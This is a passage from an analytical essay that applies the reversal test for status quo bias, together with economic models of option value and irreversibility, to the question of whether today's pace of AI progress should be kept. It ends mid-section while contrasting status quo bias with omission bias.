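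Bostrom and Ord think that people overlook pleasant surprises because disasters are easier to imagine. They describe a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an apelike ancestor of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and would have missed them by staying as it was. Bostrom and Ord conclude that our uncertainty about the ultimate results of greater intelligence counts strongly in its favour.

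That conclusion is too strong. The story is about a change we already know turned out well, at least for those of us who tell it. If another species had become cleverer and then destroyed itself with its inventions, nobody would be left to tell the opposite story. The example shows that unforeseen gains can be enormous, but not how often they exceed unforeseen losses.

A cautious person may want to give extra weight to possible losses, but this is a better argument against large changes than against small ones. If we halve a step, we roughly halve its expected gain, but we cut the variance of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty, to a quarter. Suppose a step of size *h* has an expected gain of 2*h*, and a very cautious person subtracts 10*h*² for the uncertainty. A full step (*h* = 1) is then worth 2 − 10 = −8, but a tenth of a step is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1, so even this person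 should take the small step.

The calculation fails if some danger remains however small the change is. For example, a general anaesthetic carries the same risk whether the surgeon plans a large improvement or a tiny one. People who reject small changes because of risk should be able to say where this fixed danger comes from.

### Benefits to people who do not yet exist

The last of the four replies concerns who receives the benefits. According to *person-affecting ethics*, we should benefit people who exist or who will exist whatever we decide, but we have no general moral reason to create new people on the grounds that their lives would be good. If enhancement mainly meant that cleverer children were born in place of others, its benefits might not count on this view.

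Bostrom and Ord answer that people who already exist would benefit too, since a more capable younger generation could find more cures and take better care of them in old age. Their argument about enhancing existing adults is simpler. Hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent. If a small loss of intelligence would be bad for me, either a small gain would be good for me or I should explain why I happen to have the ideal amount. The objection is stronger when the change is very large, because it might turn me into a different person. But Bostrom and Ord point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

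A person-affecting view does not generally favour the present pace of AI progress either. Bostrom (2026) applies such a view to the question of when to develop *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, existing people often do best by accepting even a high probability of catastrophe. With many of the settings he tried, the best plan was to advance quickly until the systems were capable enough, then pause briefly before fully deploying them. These results leave out the interests of future generations, which many people would consider decisive. But even someone who accepts the results has a reason to speed up and later slow down, rather than keep the present pace.

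### Attempts that backfire

People can only try to change a quantity, and they may fail. Clarke therefore argues that the reversal test should ask about *attempts* to raise or lower it. Someone may think, for example, that a cleverer population would be good and still expect any programme to create one to do harm.

Browne and Clarke (2019), in *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, repeat an example from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Doctors increase a mother's empathy to improve her moral judgement. She now feels so strongly for her child that she steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education. Bostrom and Ord's two curves illustrate a different risk. Their society reaches the value it was aiming for and then finds out whether it is an improvement, whereas the mother's judgement, which the doctors meant to improve, gets worse.

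If the test is about attempts, people can meet the burden of justification without arguing that the present value is best. Clarke thinks they need only show that an attempt to change it is more likely to harm than to help. He thinks Bostrom and Ord missed this answer, although their replies about transition costs and risk come close. Those replies do not require the present value to be best either, but neither covers an attempt that moves the quantity the wrong way.

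The standard "more likely to harm than to help" is incomplete, however, because it ignores the size of the harm and the benefit. An attempt with a 60% chance of losing 1 unit and a 40% chance of gaining 5 is more likely to harm, but its expected value is 2 − 0.6 = +1.4.

Clarke later argued, with Tamara Browne, that opponents of enhancement make too much of the danger that attempts at improvement will backfire. They say that conservatives like to mention the planned economies of the communist countries but tend to leave out the Marshall Plan and the abolition of slavery. They add that familiar methods backfire too. For example, some people who tried to become better through religion ended up taking part in persecution and war. To know whether a new method is unusually dangerous, one has to compare it with the record of the old ones.

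People can also correct some failures. When electricity first came into homes it killed many people, including some who tried to light the socket with a match, but this soon became less of a problem as users learned what to do. By contrast, rabbits and cane toads are still pests in Australia long after people introduced them. Browne and Clarke recommend controlled trials, which reveal a problem while it affects only a few people and may show how to reverse it. They concede that some effects appear only when a whole population changes, and that researchers usually cannot run a trial on that scale. This matters for AI because a policy that works in one company may have different effects when every company follows it.

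Bostrom warns in his working paper that badly implemented pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. Someone who wants to keep the current pace could cite both this risk and the dangers of acceleration. That would properly answer the reversal test, provided there is evidence for both.

Clarke's last criticism is that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed. Suppose one person feels that an attempt to raise intelligence would end badly, another feels that it would go well, and both have only intuition to rely on. The pessimist's reason would be good enough if it were true, but the optimist doesn't believe it. Reversing the question does not help them find out who is right, so Clarke thinks applying the test to their dispute is pointless.

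This is a serious limitation, because Bostrom and Ord proposed the test for subjects where people have to rely on intuition. If nobody knows the long-run effects of faster or slower AI progress, Clarke's point might seem to make the test useless for the whole debate.

A pessimist might say that ignorance of the long-run effects does not show that a change is safe, but it does not support pessimism either. By Clarke's own standard, people who defend the present value must have some reason to expect harm from an attempt to change it, and someone who has no idea what the long-run effects would be has no such reason. They must also expect harm from changes in both directions. Critics of enhancement can easily explain why lowering intelligence would be harmful, so they need their intuition only to argue against raising it. Someone who wants the pace of AI left alone usually needs to defend two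 separate predictions, that trying to slow it would do harm and that trying to speed it up would too. A general feeling that meddling goes wrong cannot support both, because AI companies are already trying to speed it up and their efforts are part of the present pace.

Part of the dispute is also about effects we can observe fairly soon. If one company paused for six months, we would find out whether its customers went to competitors. Clarke's limit applies to whatever is still in dispute after people have used such evidence, which may still be the most important part. Either side's intuition about that part may be biased, and the simple test cannot decide between them.

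### Sorting good reasons from suspect ones

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) sorts the reasons people give for keeping things as they are and argues that status quo bias is sometimes rational. He uses the term more broadly than Bostrom and Ord, who reserve it for an error. He means any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is reasonable.

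Nebel counts transition costs and uncertainty among the good reasons for staying put. He adds the effort of making a decision, which Bostrom and Ord do not discuss. For example, a cyclist who always takes the same route may know of a shorter or prettier one, but would have to think about it on every journey. The suspect reasons include the mere fact that something has existed for a long time, the money people have already spent on it, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains, and omission bias, which the fifth step checks for.

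Nebel gives a useful way to find out which reason someone's objection to a change depends on. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost. The genie would reverse all the road signs and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven on the right. Transition costs are an excellent reason to keep driving on the left, but once the genie has removed them, many people would see no reason left. We can make the same offer to anyone who cites a cost. If somebody opposes a slower pace of AI progress because the regulations would be clumsy, we can ask whether they would accept it from a genie who needed no regulations. If they would still refuse, they have another reason and should say what it is.

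People who cannot rank the alternatives may have a different reason for staying put, which Nebel mentions in a note on the economist Michael Mandler. A teacher, for example, might be unable to say whether nursing would be better than her job, worse, or equally good. She could swap teaching for nursing, and later swap nursing for a teaching job that is just like her first one but pays less. She would not consider either new job worse than the one she was leaving, yet she would end up doing the same work for less money. She can avoid this by leaving a job only for one that she considers at least as good.

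The rule is sensible, and it could appeal to people who find the possible futures of AI too different to compare. But it would protect any starting point, and would have kept the teacher in nursing if she had begun as a nurse. It also gives her no grounds for saying that nursing would be a mistake, so people who rely on it should say that they cannot rank the alternatives, not that change would be bad.

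### Conservatism about existing value

Nebel's main defence of the status quo rests on an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He thinks we should value a particular thing as the thing it is, not merely for the amount of value it contains. We may also value something because of our own relation to it.

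Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. The new children do not make up for the loss, however good they are, because Job had reason to want the children he already had. Nebel thinks we have a similar reason to preserve great works of art, cultures and institutions.

If that is right, a critic of enhancement has a new answer to the reversal test. Raising human intelligence and lowering it might both destroy something valuable that exists now, such as our ways of life or our culture's understanding of itself. It would then be no coincidence that the present level seems better than the levels on either side. People at any level would have a reason to stay there, because valuable things would have grown up around it.

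Nebel says this only partly defends the critic, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still matter more. The principle also gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, which have no value. He warns that people may use the principle to rationalise a preference they already have.

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, expands on that last danger. Because people have status quo bias, they would find Cohen's principle attractive even if it were false, so its attractiveness is poor evidence for it. This should lower our confidence in the principle, though it does not refute it. The post also offers a dilemma. If replacing a child counts as a single loss of 1,000 units of value, parents should accept a new child who would be happier by 1,500 units, which is what Cohen's supporters wanted to avoid. If the loss instead continues for as long as the original person would have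 lived, a very long series of replacements, each with someone happier, could end in a world of extremely happy people that is somehow worse than the one it started from.

One reader commented on the post that a sensible conservative already accepts replacement when the improvement is large enough. Cohen does accept this, but I doubt that many parents refuse to exchange a child because the gain would be too small.

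A better explanation is that they have a history with the child. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo. Most of us would not let him destroy his *David* to make a better statue from the same rare material. But if he had just finished a statue of Eve and thought of a better one that he could make only by destroying it, the case for letting him do so would seem much stronger, although the *Eve* exists just as much as the *David* does. Pugh and colleagues conclude that a thing's history, and our part in that history, matter more than its mere existence.

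Others have explained Cohen's examples in similar ways. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who judge acts by their consequences can count historical significance as one of the things that make an object valuable. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain people feel when they lose something they are attached to. That pain is close to a transition cost, and we can weigh it like any other. On either explanation, a defender of the status quo should be able to say what the valuable thing is and how it matters to people, not just that it exists.

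The appeal to Cohen is a weak defence of today's pace of AI progress, because nobody has a cherished history with a rate of progress. The pace matters because of its effects on other things, such as crafts, professions and ways of teaching. Faster progress would presumably replace more of these each year, so people who want to preserve them have a reason to prefer a slower pace. But Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen's view also gives us reason to extend the lives of existing people. Some of those people may be waiting for medicines that faster progress would bring. Cohen's principle gives weight to both concerns, but it does not show that they balance at the present pace.

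### Option value as an answer

Someone who wants to stay put in order to keep options open can admit that a different value would probably be better than the present one, just as a defender of American miles can admit that kilometres would be better. They argue that one move would be harder to undo than the other, and that people will be able to choose better when they know more. This can meet the burden of justification. The argument resembles the reply about risk, but a danger can be a reason to stay put even if nobody will ever learn more about it, whereas the usual argument for keeping options open depends on learning.

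The wish to keep options open can justify opposing an increase without justifying the current level. Suppose a forester fells 100 old trees a year. She opposes felling more because nobody can put back a tree that took 300 years to grow. This answers half of the reversal test well, but it is also a reason to fell fewer than 100, since she can fell next year any tree she leaves standing this year. To defend keeping the number at 100, she has to find something she would lose by felling fewer.

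She might find a reason not to fell fewer trees. Perhaps the only sawmill in the valley would close permanently if she supplied fewer than 95. Felling more and felling fewer would then both risk a loss that is hard to reverse, and she could explain that the best number is close to the present one because the mill's owners built it for a harvest of about this size. Her case depends on facts about the mill that other people can check. Without them, "it keeps our options open" would have explained only why she should not fell more.

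The pace of AI progress is like the number of trees felled each year. If slower progress always closes off fewer options, the argument supports going slower than today's pace, and a person who accepts this passes the test as Sandel does. A person who still wants to keep today's pace needs another reason, such as that slowing down could delay medicines or let less careful developers take the lead. Their defence then depends on that reason just as much as on option value, so we have to judge that reason too.

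Option value can be a reason to make a change that one is unsure about. If a government could lift a slowdown at any time, it might try one for a year, in the spirit of the controlled trials that Browne and Clarke recommend, and learn things it could not learn by leaving the pace alone. This assumes that the slowdown would be easy to lift and that a year of it would not do too much harm. People who say that slowing down is the reversible course usually accept the first assumption, so they have less reason than others to refuse the trial.

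Staying put makes most sense when a move in either direction would be hard to undo and staying would not. A museum might be unsure whether to clean an old painting, which would permanently remove a layer that may be original, or to cover it with a permanent coating. If the painting is stable, leaving it alone keeps both options open, and the museum can defend that choice without claiming that the painting looks its best today. The argument fails if the paint is flaking, because leaving the painting alone would then slowly destroy it.

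The *level* of AI capability may resemble the painting more than the pace does. Models that thousands of people have copied are hard to withdraw, and more capable ones released later may be just as hard to withdraw. Someone who wants to keep options open could therefore argue for holding the level where it is. But that would require a halt, so the argument does not support continuing at today's pace.

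People who defend today's pace on the grounds that it keeps options open should be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and which findings would lead them to choose a different pace. If no finding could change their minds, waiting for one can't improve their decision. The person who wanted governments to decide in five years might, for example, be waiting to see whether researchers can reliably detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems before release. If researchers have the answer after five years and the person asks for five more without naming anything else to wait for, option value no longer explains the preference for waiting.

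## Working out what waiting is worth when both courses close options

Someone who wants to wait five years, and can say what they hope to learn, still has to show that the knowledge would be worth more than what is lost by waiting. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to make this comparison for decisions about wild land. They began with cases in which going ahead closes off a choice and waiting does not. The comparison is fairly simple in those cases, but it is harder when waiting closes off choices too.

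### The two-period model

Most later work starts from a model in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry published a similar model the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, which Sunstein summarises, the authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging.

There are two periods, now and later. The authorities know what logging would earn now, but not how much people will come to value the standing forest. If they log now, the forest is gone in both periods. If they keep it, they can still log it later, when they will know what it is worth.

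Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, work through a version with simple algebra. Let *B* be the gain from logging now. In the later period, having logged brings a further gain *G* with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the forest proves more valuable standing, and having logged brings a loss *L*. The authorities can then compare three values:

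- Logging now is worth *B* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
- Keeping the forest and choosing later without new information is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, or 0 if that figure is negative, because then they never log.
- Keeping the forest and choosing later with full information is worth *pG*, because they log only if it will bring the gain.

As an invented example, let *B* be 10, *G* 60, *L* 40 and *p* one half. Logging now is worth 10 + 30 − 20 = 20. Keeping the forest is worth 10 if officials learn nothing and 30 if they learn everything. Officials will therefore log at once if they overlook the chance to learn, and wait if they take it into account.

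Quasi-option value is the value of waiting and then choosing with new information, minus the value of waiting and then choosing without it. In this example it is 30 − 10 = 20. Fisher and Hanemann compare it to a tax on development. If officials who ignore learning had to pay a tax of 20 to log now, they would value logging at 0 and waiting at 10, and would correctly keep the forest.

With full learning, waiting is better than logging now whenever (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *B*. The left side is the expected loss that the authorities avoid by finding out first, and the right side is what they give up by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) states the same rule for business investment: a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the information is worth.

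The gain *G* has dropped out of the comparison because, if logging turns out well, the authorities get *G* whether they logged at the start or waited and logged later. Critics of waiting therefore have to show that it would reduce or delay the benefits, or lose the chance of them, not just that the benefits might be large.

### What the premium does not show

Quasi-option value is never negative in this model, but waiting can still be a mistake. If logging now earns 25 instead of 10, it is worth 35 in all, compared with 30 for waiting, even though the quasi-option value is still 20. Arrow and Fisher wrote that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist A. Myrick Freeman later denied that quasi-option value was always positive because he had confused it with the net advantage of preservation, which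 here is 30 − 35 = −5.

Analysts can also easily count the same benefit twice. The OECD's chapter *Quasi-Option Value* warns against adding quasi-option value to a forest's other benefits, as if it were like timber or recreation. Quasi-option value corrects estimates that leave out learning, so an analyst who has allowed for waiting, learning and then choosing has already included it.

The size of the correction depends on how much people would learn and how they would learn it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast. A company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, so it would learn little by waiting without drilling. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants in a forest without cutting the forest down.

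If people can learn only by going ahead, the prospect of learning is a reason to go ahead at least a little. How far they should go depends on how much a small step reveals. A few wells might settle the question of the oil, while felling a few trees might reveal nothing about the effects of clearing a whole valley. Fisher and Hanemann thought that in most environmental decisions people could do the research without going ahead, but they regarded this as a question of fact for each case.

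The model also assumes that benefits rise in a straight line, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines more complex cases and finds that uncertainty favours holding back in more of them than economists had recognised. An exception is people with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later.

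There is little evidence about how large these effects are in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, either now or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation people implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvements. That survey had only 158 respondents, and they were not spending real money. Anyone who says the value of learning is large or negligible needs evidence about the particular decision.

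### When waiting closes options too

In the redwood example, waiting costs the authorities a period of income but leaves every choice open. In pollution policy, waiting can close options too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers, nobody can get the money back if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the government waits, some of the pollution will remain for a long time whatever it does later, which is a reason to act. Pindyck calls the damage avoided by acting early a "sunk benefit", to match the sunk cost of the equipment.

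*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) analyses the same tension. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, or to invest less today in equipment that may prove useless. Pindyck reports that, in a related model of Kolstad's, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if a policy has no sunk costs, but uncertainty could justify either more or less initial pollution if the policy's costs are partly sunk.

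The net premium for keeping options open can therefore favour either waiting or acting, because each course preserves something that the other would lose. Sunstein says that we are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and gives the example of countries that cut their use of fossil fuels by building nuclear power stations, which could cause irreversible harm of their own. He compared the losses on both sides and judged that the irreversible losses from climate change were serious enough to justify irreversible spending on cutting emissions.

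An example in Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how easily the answer can change. A government can permanently stop emissions of a pollutant, at a sunk cost of $2 billion, either now or in ten years. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment. In ten years the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The discount rate is 4% a year, and the pollutant decays at 2% a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, since the benefits come to $2.5 billion. But if the government waits, there is an even chance it will never need to spend the money.

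| Pindyck's assumptions | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Damage will be $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost in ten years | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Pindyck chose these numbers for illustration, so we can't use them to decide whether any real government should wait. But they show that two people could agree about the costs, the uncertainty and the value of learning, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the pollutant decays at 2% a year and the other thinks it decays at 1%.

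Surprisingly, when the damage is either $0 or $40, the case for waiting is stronger even though the worst outcome is worse. The average damage is still $20. If the news is bad, the government will stop the emissions in ten years anyway, so the extra uncertainty matters only when the news is good and the government has avoided spending the money. Similarly, the gain *G* dropped out of the logging example. This reasoning depends on the government still being able to act effectively after bad news, so it would fail if the pollution could cause a disaster within the ten years.

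Slower decay strengthens the case for acting now, whether or not anyone will learn anything, because pollution that lasts longer does more damage in total. By Pindyck's formula, the benefits of acting now rise from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Sunstein makes a related point when he says that calling a harm irreversible is often a way of saying that it is serious.

Pindyck's earlier paper helps separate permanence from lost choices. In its model, the government can act at any time, and the damage per ton drifts unpredictably. If damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, uncertainty multiplies the damage threshold for acting by a factor that does not depend on how fast the pollutant decays. With a 4% discount rate, no upward trend and a volatility of 20% a year, that factor is 2, so the government should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later confirmed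 his solution for proportional damage but found his solution for damage rising with the square of the pollution wrong.

In this version the chance to learn always favours waiting, even if the pollutant never decays, because each new ton does the same damage however much is already there. Today's emissions cause permanent harm, but they do not remove the choice to cut later or make it less useful. They would remove that choice if they could push an ice sheet past the point where later cuts could save it. Someone who argues for acting early to keep options open should be able to name a later choice that would disappear or become less useful, as well as a lasting harm.

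### Whether every act is irreversible

If both acting and waiting can be irreversible, one might object that everything is irreversible, since time runs one way. No act would then count as reversible, and there would be no reason to give extra weight to keeping options open.

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, accept that nobody can take back a past decision, but reply that people can repair the effects of some decisions and not others. A manufacturer who makes too many shoes this month can make fewer next month and sell the surplus, at little loss. If the manufacturer builds too large a factory, the money is gone for years and the manufacturer has much less freedom afterwards.

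Their main example is the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which people could preserve or use for geothermal power. Congress has protected the park, but it could repeal the law and allow power stations there. The country would have gone without some electricity in the meantime, though other power stations could have supplied much of it. If the power stations had come first, they would in time have lowered the underground pressure until Old Faithful and the other geysers stopped, and no later law could restore them. Both courses use up years that nobody can recover, but building the power stations also removes the option of preserving the geysers, which people may still want.

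What waiting is worth therefore depends on which valuable choices each course would remove, and how much time and money it would take to regain them. A cleared forest may eventually grow back, but Fisher and Krutilla point out that in arid country or high mountains this could take centuries, if it happened at all. Removing a dam does not restore the valley, because the reservoir has left sediment behind and different plants will grow there.

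The cost also depends on what people value. A replanted wood may be good enough for someone who wants a pleasant campsite, but no amount of money will turn it into an untouched wilderness. Fisher and Krutilla compare the replanted wood to an expert copy of a painting, which satisfies most museum visitors but not a connoisseur. So two people who agree about all the physical facts can still disagree about whether a loss is reversible.

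Fisher and Krutilla also hold that having more choices makes people better off and having fewer makes them worse off. This is doubtful as a general rule, since some choices are not worth keeping. Sunstein's example is a wisdom tooth, which hardly anyone misses even though its removal is permanent. When we count the choices that a course removes, we should weight each by how likely people are to want it and how much better it would be than the alternatives.

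The answer to the objection also applies to the costs of waiting. If a treatment arrives a year late, patients lose a year of benefit, but doctors can still use it afterwards. If the only laboratory able to make the treatment closes during that year, doctors may never be able to use it. We should count both losses, but only the second forecloses an option.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for AI or any other technology. Suppose that going ahead with a project cannot be undone, and yields +100 with probability 0.6 and −120 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 60 − 48 = 12. Never going ahead yields 0. Waiting keeps 90% of the value of whatever people then choose, because the results come later.

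If people are certain to learn how the project would turn out, they will go ahead only when it would succeed, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. If they are certain to learn nothing, they will go ahead after the wait, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If there is a 30% chance that they find out how the project would turn out and a 70% chance that they learn nothing, waiting is worth 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 10.8 = 23.76.

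So far we have assumed that the choice will survive the wait. Now suppose it may lapse, perhaps because a partner withdraws or a permit expires, leaving people with 0. They should wait only if the chance that the choice survives, multiplied by the value of waiting, is more than 12.

| Chance of full learning | Value of waiting if the choice survives | Chance of survival needed for waiting to be better |
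|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 | Above about 0.222 |
| 30% | 23.76 | Above about 0.505 |
| 0% | 10.8 | Waiting is never better |

With a 30% chance of learning, waiting is worth nearly twice as much as going ahead if the choice is sure to remain available. If the choice has a 50% chance of disappearing, waiting is slightly worse than going ahead. Someone who recommends waiting because we will know more later has considered the chance of learning but not the chance that the choice will remain available, and the comparison needs both.

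Losing the choice could also be worse than never having gone ahead. For instance, a rival might carry out the project badly, an outcome worth −20. With a 30% chance of learning, waiting would then be better only if the probability that the choice survives were above about 0.731. The calculation should include the −20 as well as the −120, though people may overlook the −20 more easily because it would result from waiting.

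Now suppose people can stop the project once it starts to go wrong, which limits the loss to 20 instead of 120. Going ahead now is then worth 60 − 8 = 52, and going ahead after waiting and learning nothing is worth 0.9 × 52 = 46.8. With a 30% chance of learning, waiting is worth 0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 46.8 = 48.96, slightly less than going ahead now, even if the choice is sure to survive. If people are certain to learn, waiting is still worth 54, slightly more than going ahead now. Most of the original case for waiting came from the assumption that nobody could stop the project, so anyone who uses that assumption should defend it.

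Economists measure the premium in this example in two ways that are easy to confuse. With certain learning, the quasi-option value is 54 − 10.8 = 43.2, while the advantage of waiting over going ahead now is 54 − 12 = 42. Traeger (2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the option value that Avinash Dixit and Pindyck use in investment theory measures the net value of waiting when people can learn. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits that net value into the value of new information and the value of postponement, which here are 43.2 and −1.2. The difference between the two measures is small in this example, but it grows with the loss from delay, and reporting only the value of the information makes waiting look better than it is.

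### How long to wait

People who favour waiting also have to say for how long. Suppose they must fix a delay of *d* years in advance, and news that would settle the matter arrives at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The chance that it has not arrived after *d* years is *e*^(−*λd*), where *e* is about 2.718. If *λ* is 0.2, the news has an 18% chance of arriving in the first year, and the average wait for it is five years.

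Let *k* be the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the value of the later choice. It combines discounting, because the results come later, with the risk that the choice lapses. For example, a discount rate of 3% a year and a 2% yearly risk of foreclosure make *k* 0.05. When the delay ends, the project is worth 60 to people who have had the news and 12 to people who have not. The value of a delay of *d* years is therefore:

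*W*(*d*) = exp(−*kd*) × (60 − 48 × exp(−*λd*))

At first, delay gains 48*λ* a year from the chance of news and loses 12*k* a year. Starting to wait is worthwhile only if the gain is larger, so *k* must be below 4*λ*. If nobody will learn anything, *λ* is 0 and people should go ahead at once. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that the news has already arrived, so each further year adds less. The best delay, *d*, satisfies exp(−*λd*) = 1.25*k*/(*λ* + *k*).

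If *λ* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the best delay is about 6.9 years. If *k* is 0.1, the best delay falls to about 4.4 years. With those values of *k*, delays of different lengths are worth the following amounts:

| Delay in years | Value if *k* = 0.05 | Value if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 25.8 |
| 7 | 33.9 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 19.7 |
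| 15 | 27.2 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 8.0 |

A person who favours a seven-year delay, and opposes both a longer and a shorter one, can therefore pass the reversal test. With *k* at 0.05, seven years is almost exactly a local optimum, for reasons that other people can check. But the person has to argue for the rates. If *k* is 0.1 instead, they should prefer a shorter delay, and waiting 20 years would be worse than going ahead at the start.

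With *k* at 0.05, waiting a year less or a year more than the best delay reduces the value by less than 1%. Defenders of a seven-year delay can say that six and eight years are both worse, but they can't reasonably say that either would be a serious mistake. If they object strongly to such a small change, the calculation does not explain why.

Slower learning can make the best delay either longer or shorter. With *k* at 0.05, the best delay rises from 6.9 years to 9.4 if *λ* falls from 0.2 to 0.05, because the news takes longer to arrive. If *λ* falls further, to 0.02, the best delay drops to 5.7 years, and at 0.0125 it is zero, because the news is no longer worth waiting for. So "we are learning slowly" could be a reason to extend a delay or to end it, depending on how slow the learning is.

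The original odds matter too. If the project had a 90% chance of success instead of 60%, going ahead would be worth 90 − 12 = 78, and learning could add only 12. Waiting would then be better only if *k* were below about 0.15*λ*. With *λ* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.05, going ahead at once is better. So two people who agree about both rates may still disagree about the delay because one is more confident that the project will succeed.

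If people fix a seven-year delay in advance and good news arrives in the first year, they have to wait six more years before they can use it. If no news has arrived by the end, they go ahead without it. Waiting until the news arrives and then acting at once is worth 60*λ*/(*λ* + *k*). When *λ* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.05, this is 48, compared with 33.9 for the best fixed delay. On these assumptions, waiting for the news is better than setting any date in advance.

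There can still be good reasons to fix a date. A government may fear that officials would never admit that the news had arrived, or companies may agree to a pause only if they know when it will end. The rates may also change over time, since researchers might learn a lot in the first two years of a delay and very little afterwards. Someone who relies on such reasons has to state them, because the value of learning does not by itself favour a fixed date.

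We can also use the formula to find the value of *k* that would justify a given delay. If *λ* is 0.2, a five-year delay is best only when *k* is about 0.083, so anyone who defends exactly five years is committed to a value close to that. They might support it with evidence about how often such choices lapse and how much people lose by getting the benefits late. But if they chose five years first and then looked for a *k* to fit, the calculation gives them no reason to prefer five years to four or six.

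## Telling status quo bias from omission bias

A person who settles on a five-year wait before working out its value may have status quo bias, an attachment to the present state of things. They may instead have omission bias, a dislike of taking any step that could do harm, whatever the present state is. The simple reversal test cannot distinguish the two. Speeding up AI progress and slowing it down both usually require someone to intervene, so a person who rejects both may be showing omission bias rather than a preference for today's pace. The difference matters because the two biases can favour opposite courses, as in the running bath example.

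### Why the two usually go together

In most situations people keep what they have by doing nothing. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and then allowed to swap. About half the students should have preferred the other gift, yet roughly 90% kept the one they had. To swap, a student had to raise a card marked "Trade". The students may have become attached to their gifts, or they may just have been reluctant to raise the card.

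The best-known experiments on status quo bias have the same problem. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. One was how a highway commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students saw four possible divisions with no status quo, while others learned that the commission already used one of the four. Without a status quo, 18% of students chose to spend 70% of the money on cars. That share was 52% when this was the existing division and 16% when a different one was.

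Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a formula to all the answers. If a share *n* of people would choose an option when there is no status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* when something else is. If two options would otherwise tie at 50%, making one the status quo moves them to about 59% and 41%. The advantage is relatively larger for unpopular options. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose rises to about 25% when it is the status quo.

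Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these decisions with groups of 311 and 316 Americans, having published their study plan in advance. They found clear support for the bias in the decisions about the safety budget, an investment and a college job, but little in the one about the colour of a new car. They suggest that changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and has a predictable result, while people who imagined changing jobs may have thought about moving house and leaving friends. If so, the responses to the other questions partly reflected reasonable concern about transition costs, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tried to rule out.

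In the Californian electricity survey, about 60% of each group preferred the supply they already had. These were real households who knew what that supply was like, but they could also have kept it without doing anything, so the survey does not show whether status quo bias or omission bias was responsible.

### Experiments that separate them

To separate status quo bias from omission bias, an experimenter needs a situation that will change unless somebody acts. *Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) describes several. In one, Frank's investment manager asks whether he objects to moving his money into another company's shares. Frank does not object, and the money moves. Henry's manager makes a similar proposal, but Henry objects and keeps the shares he has. Each man later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had answered differently.

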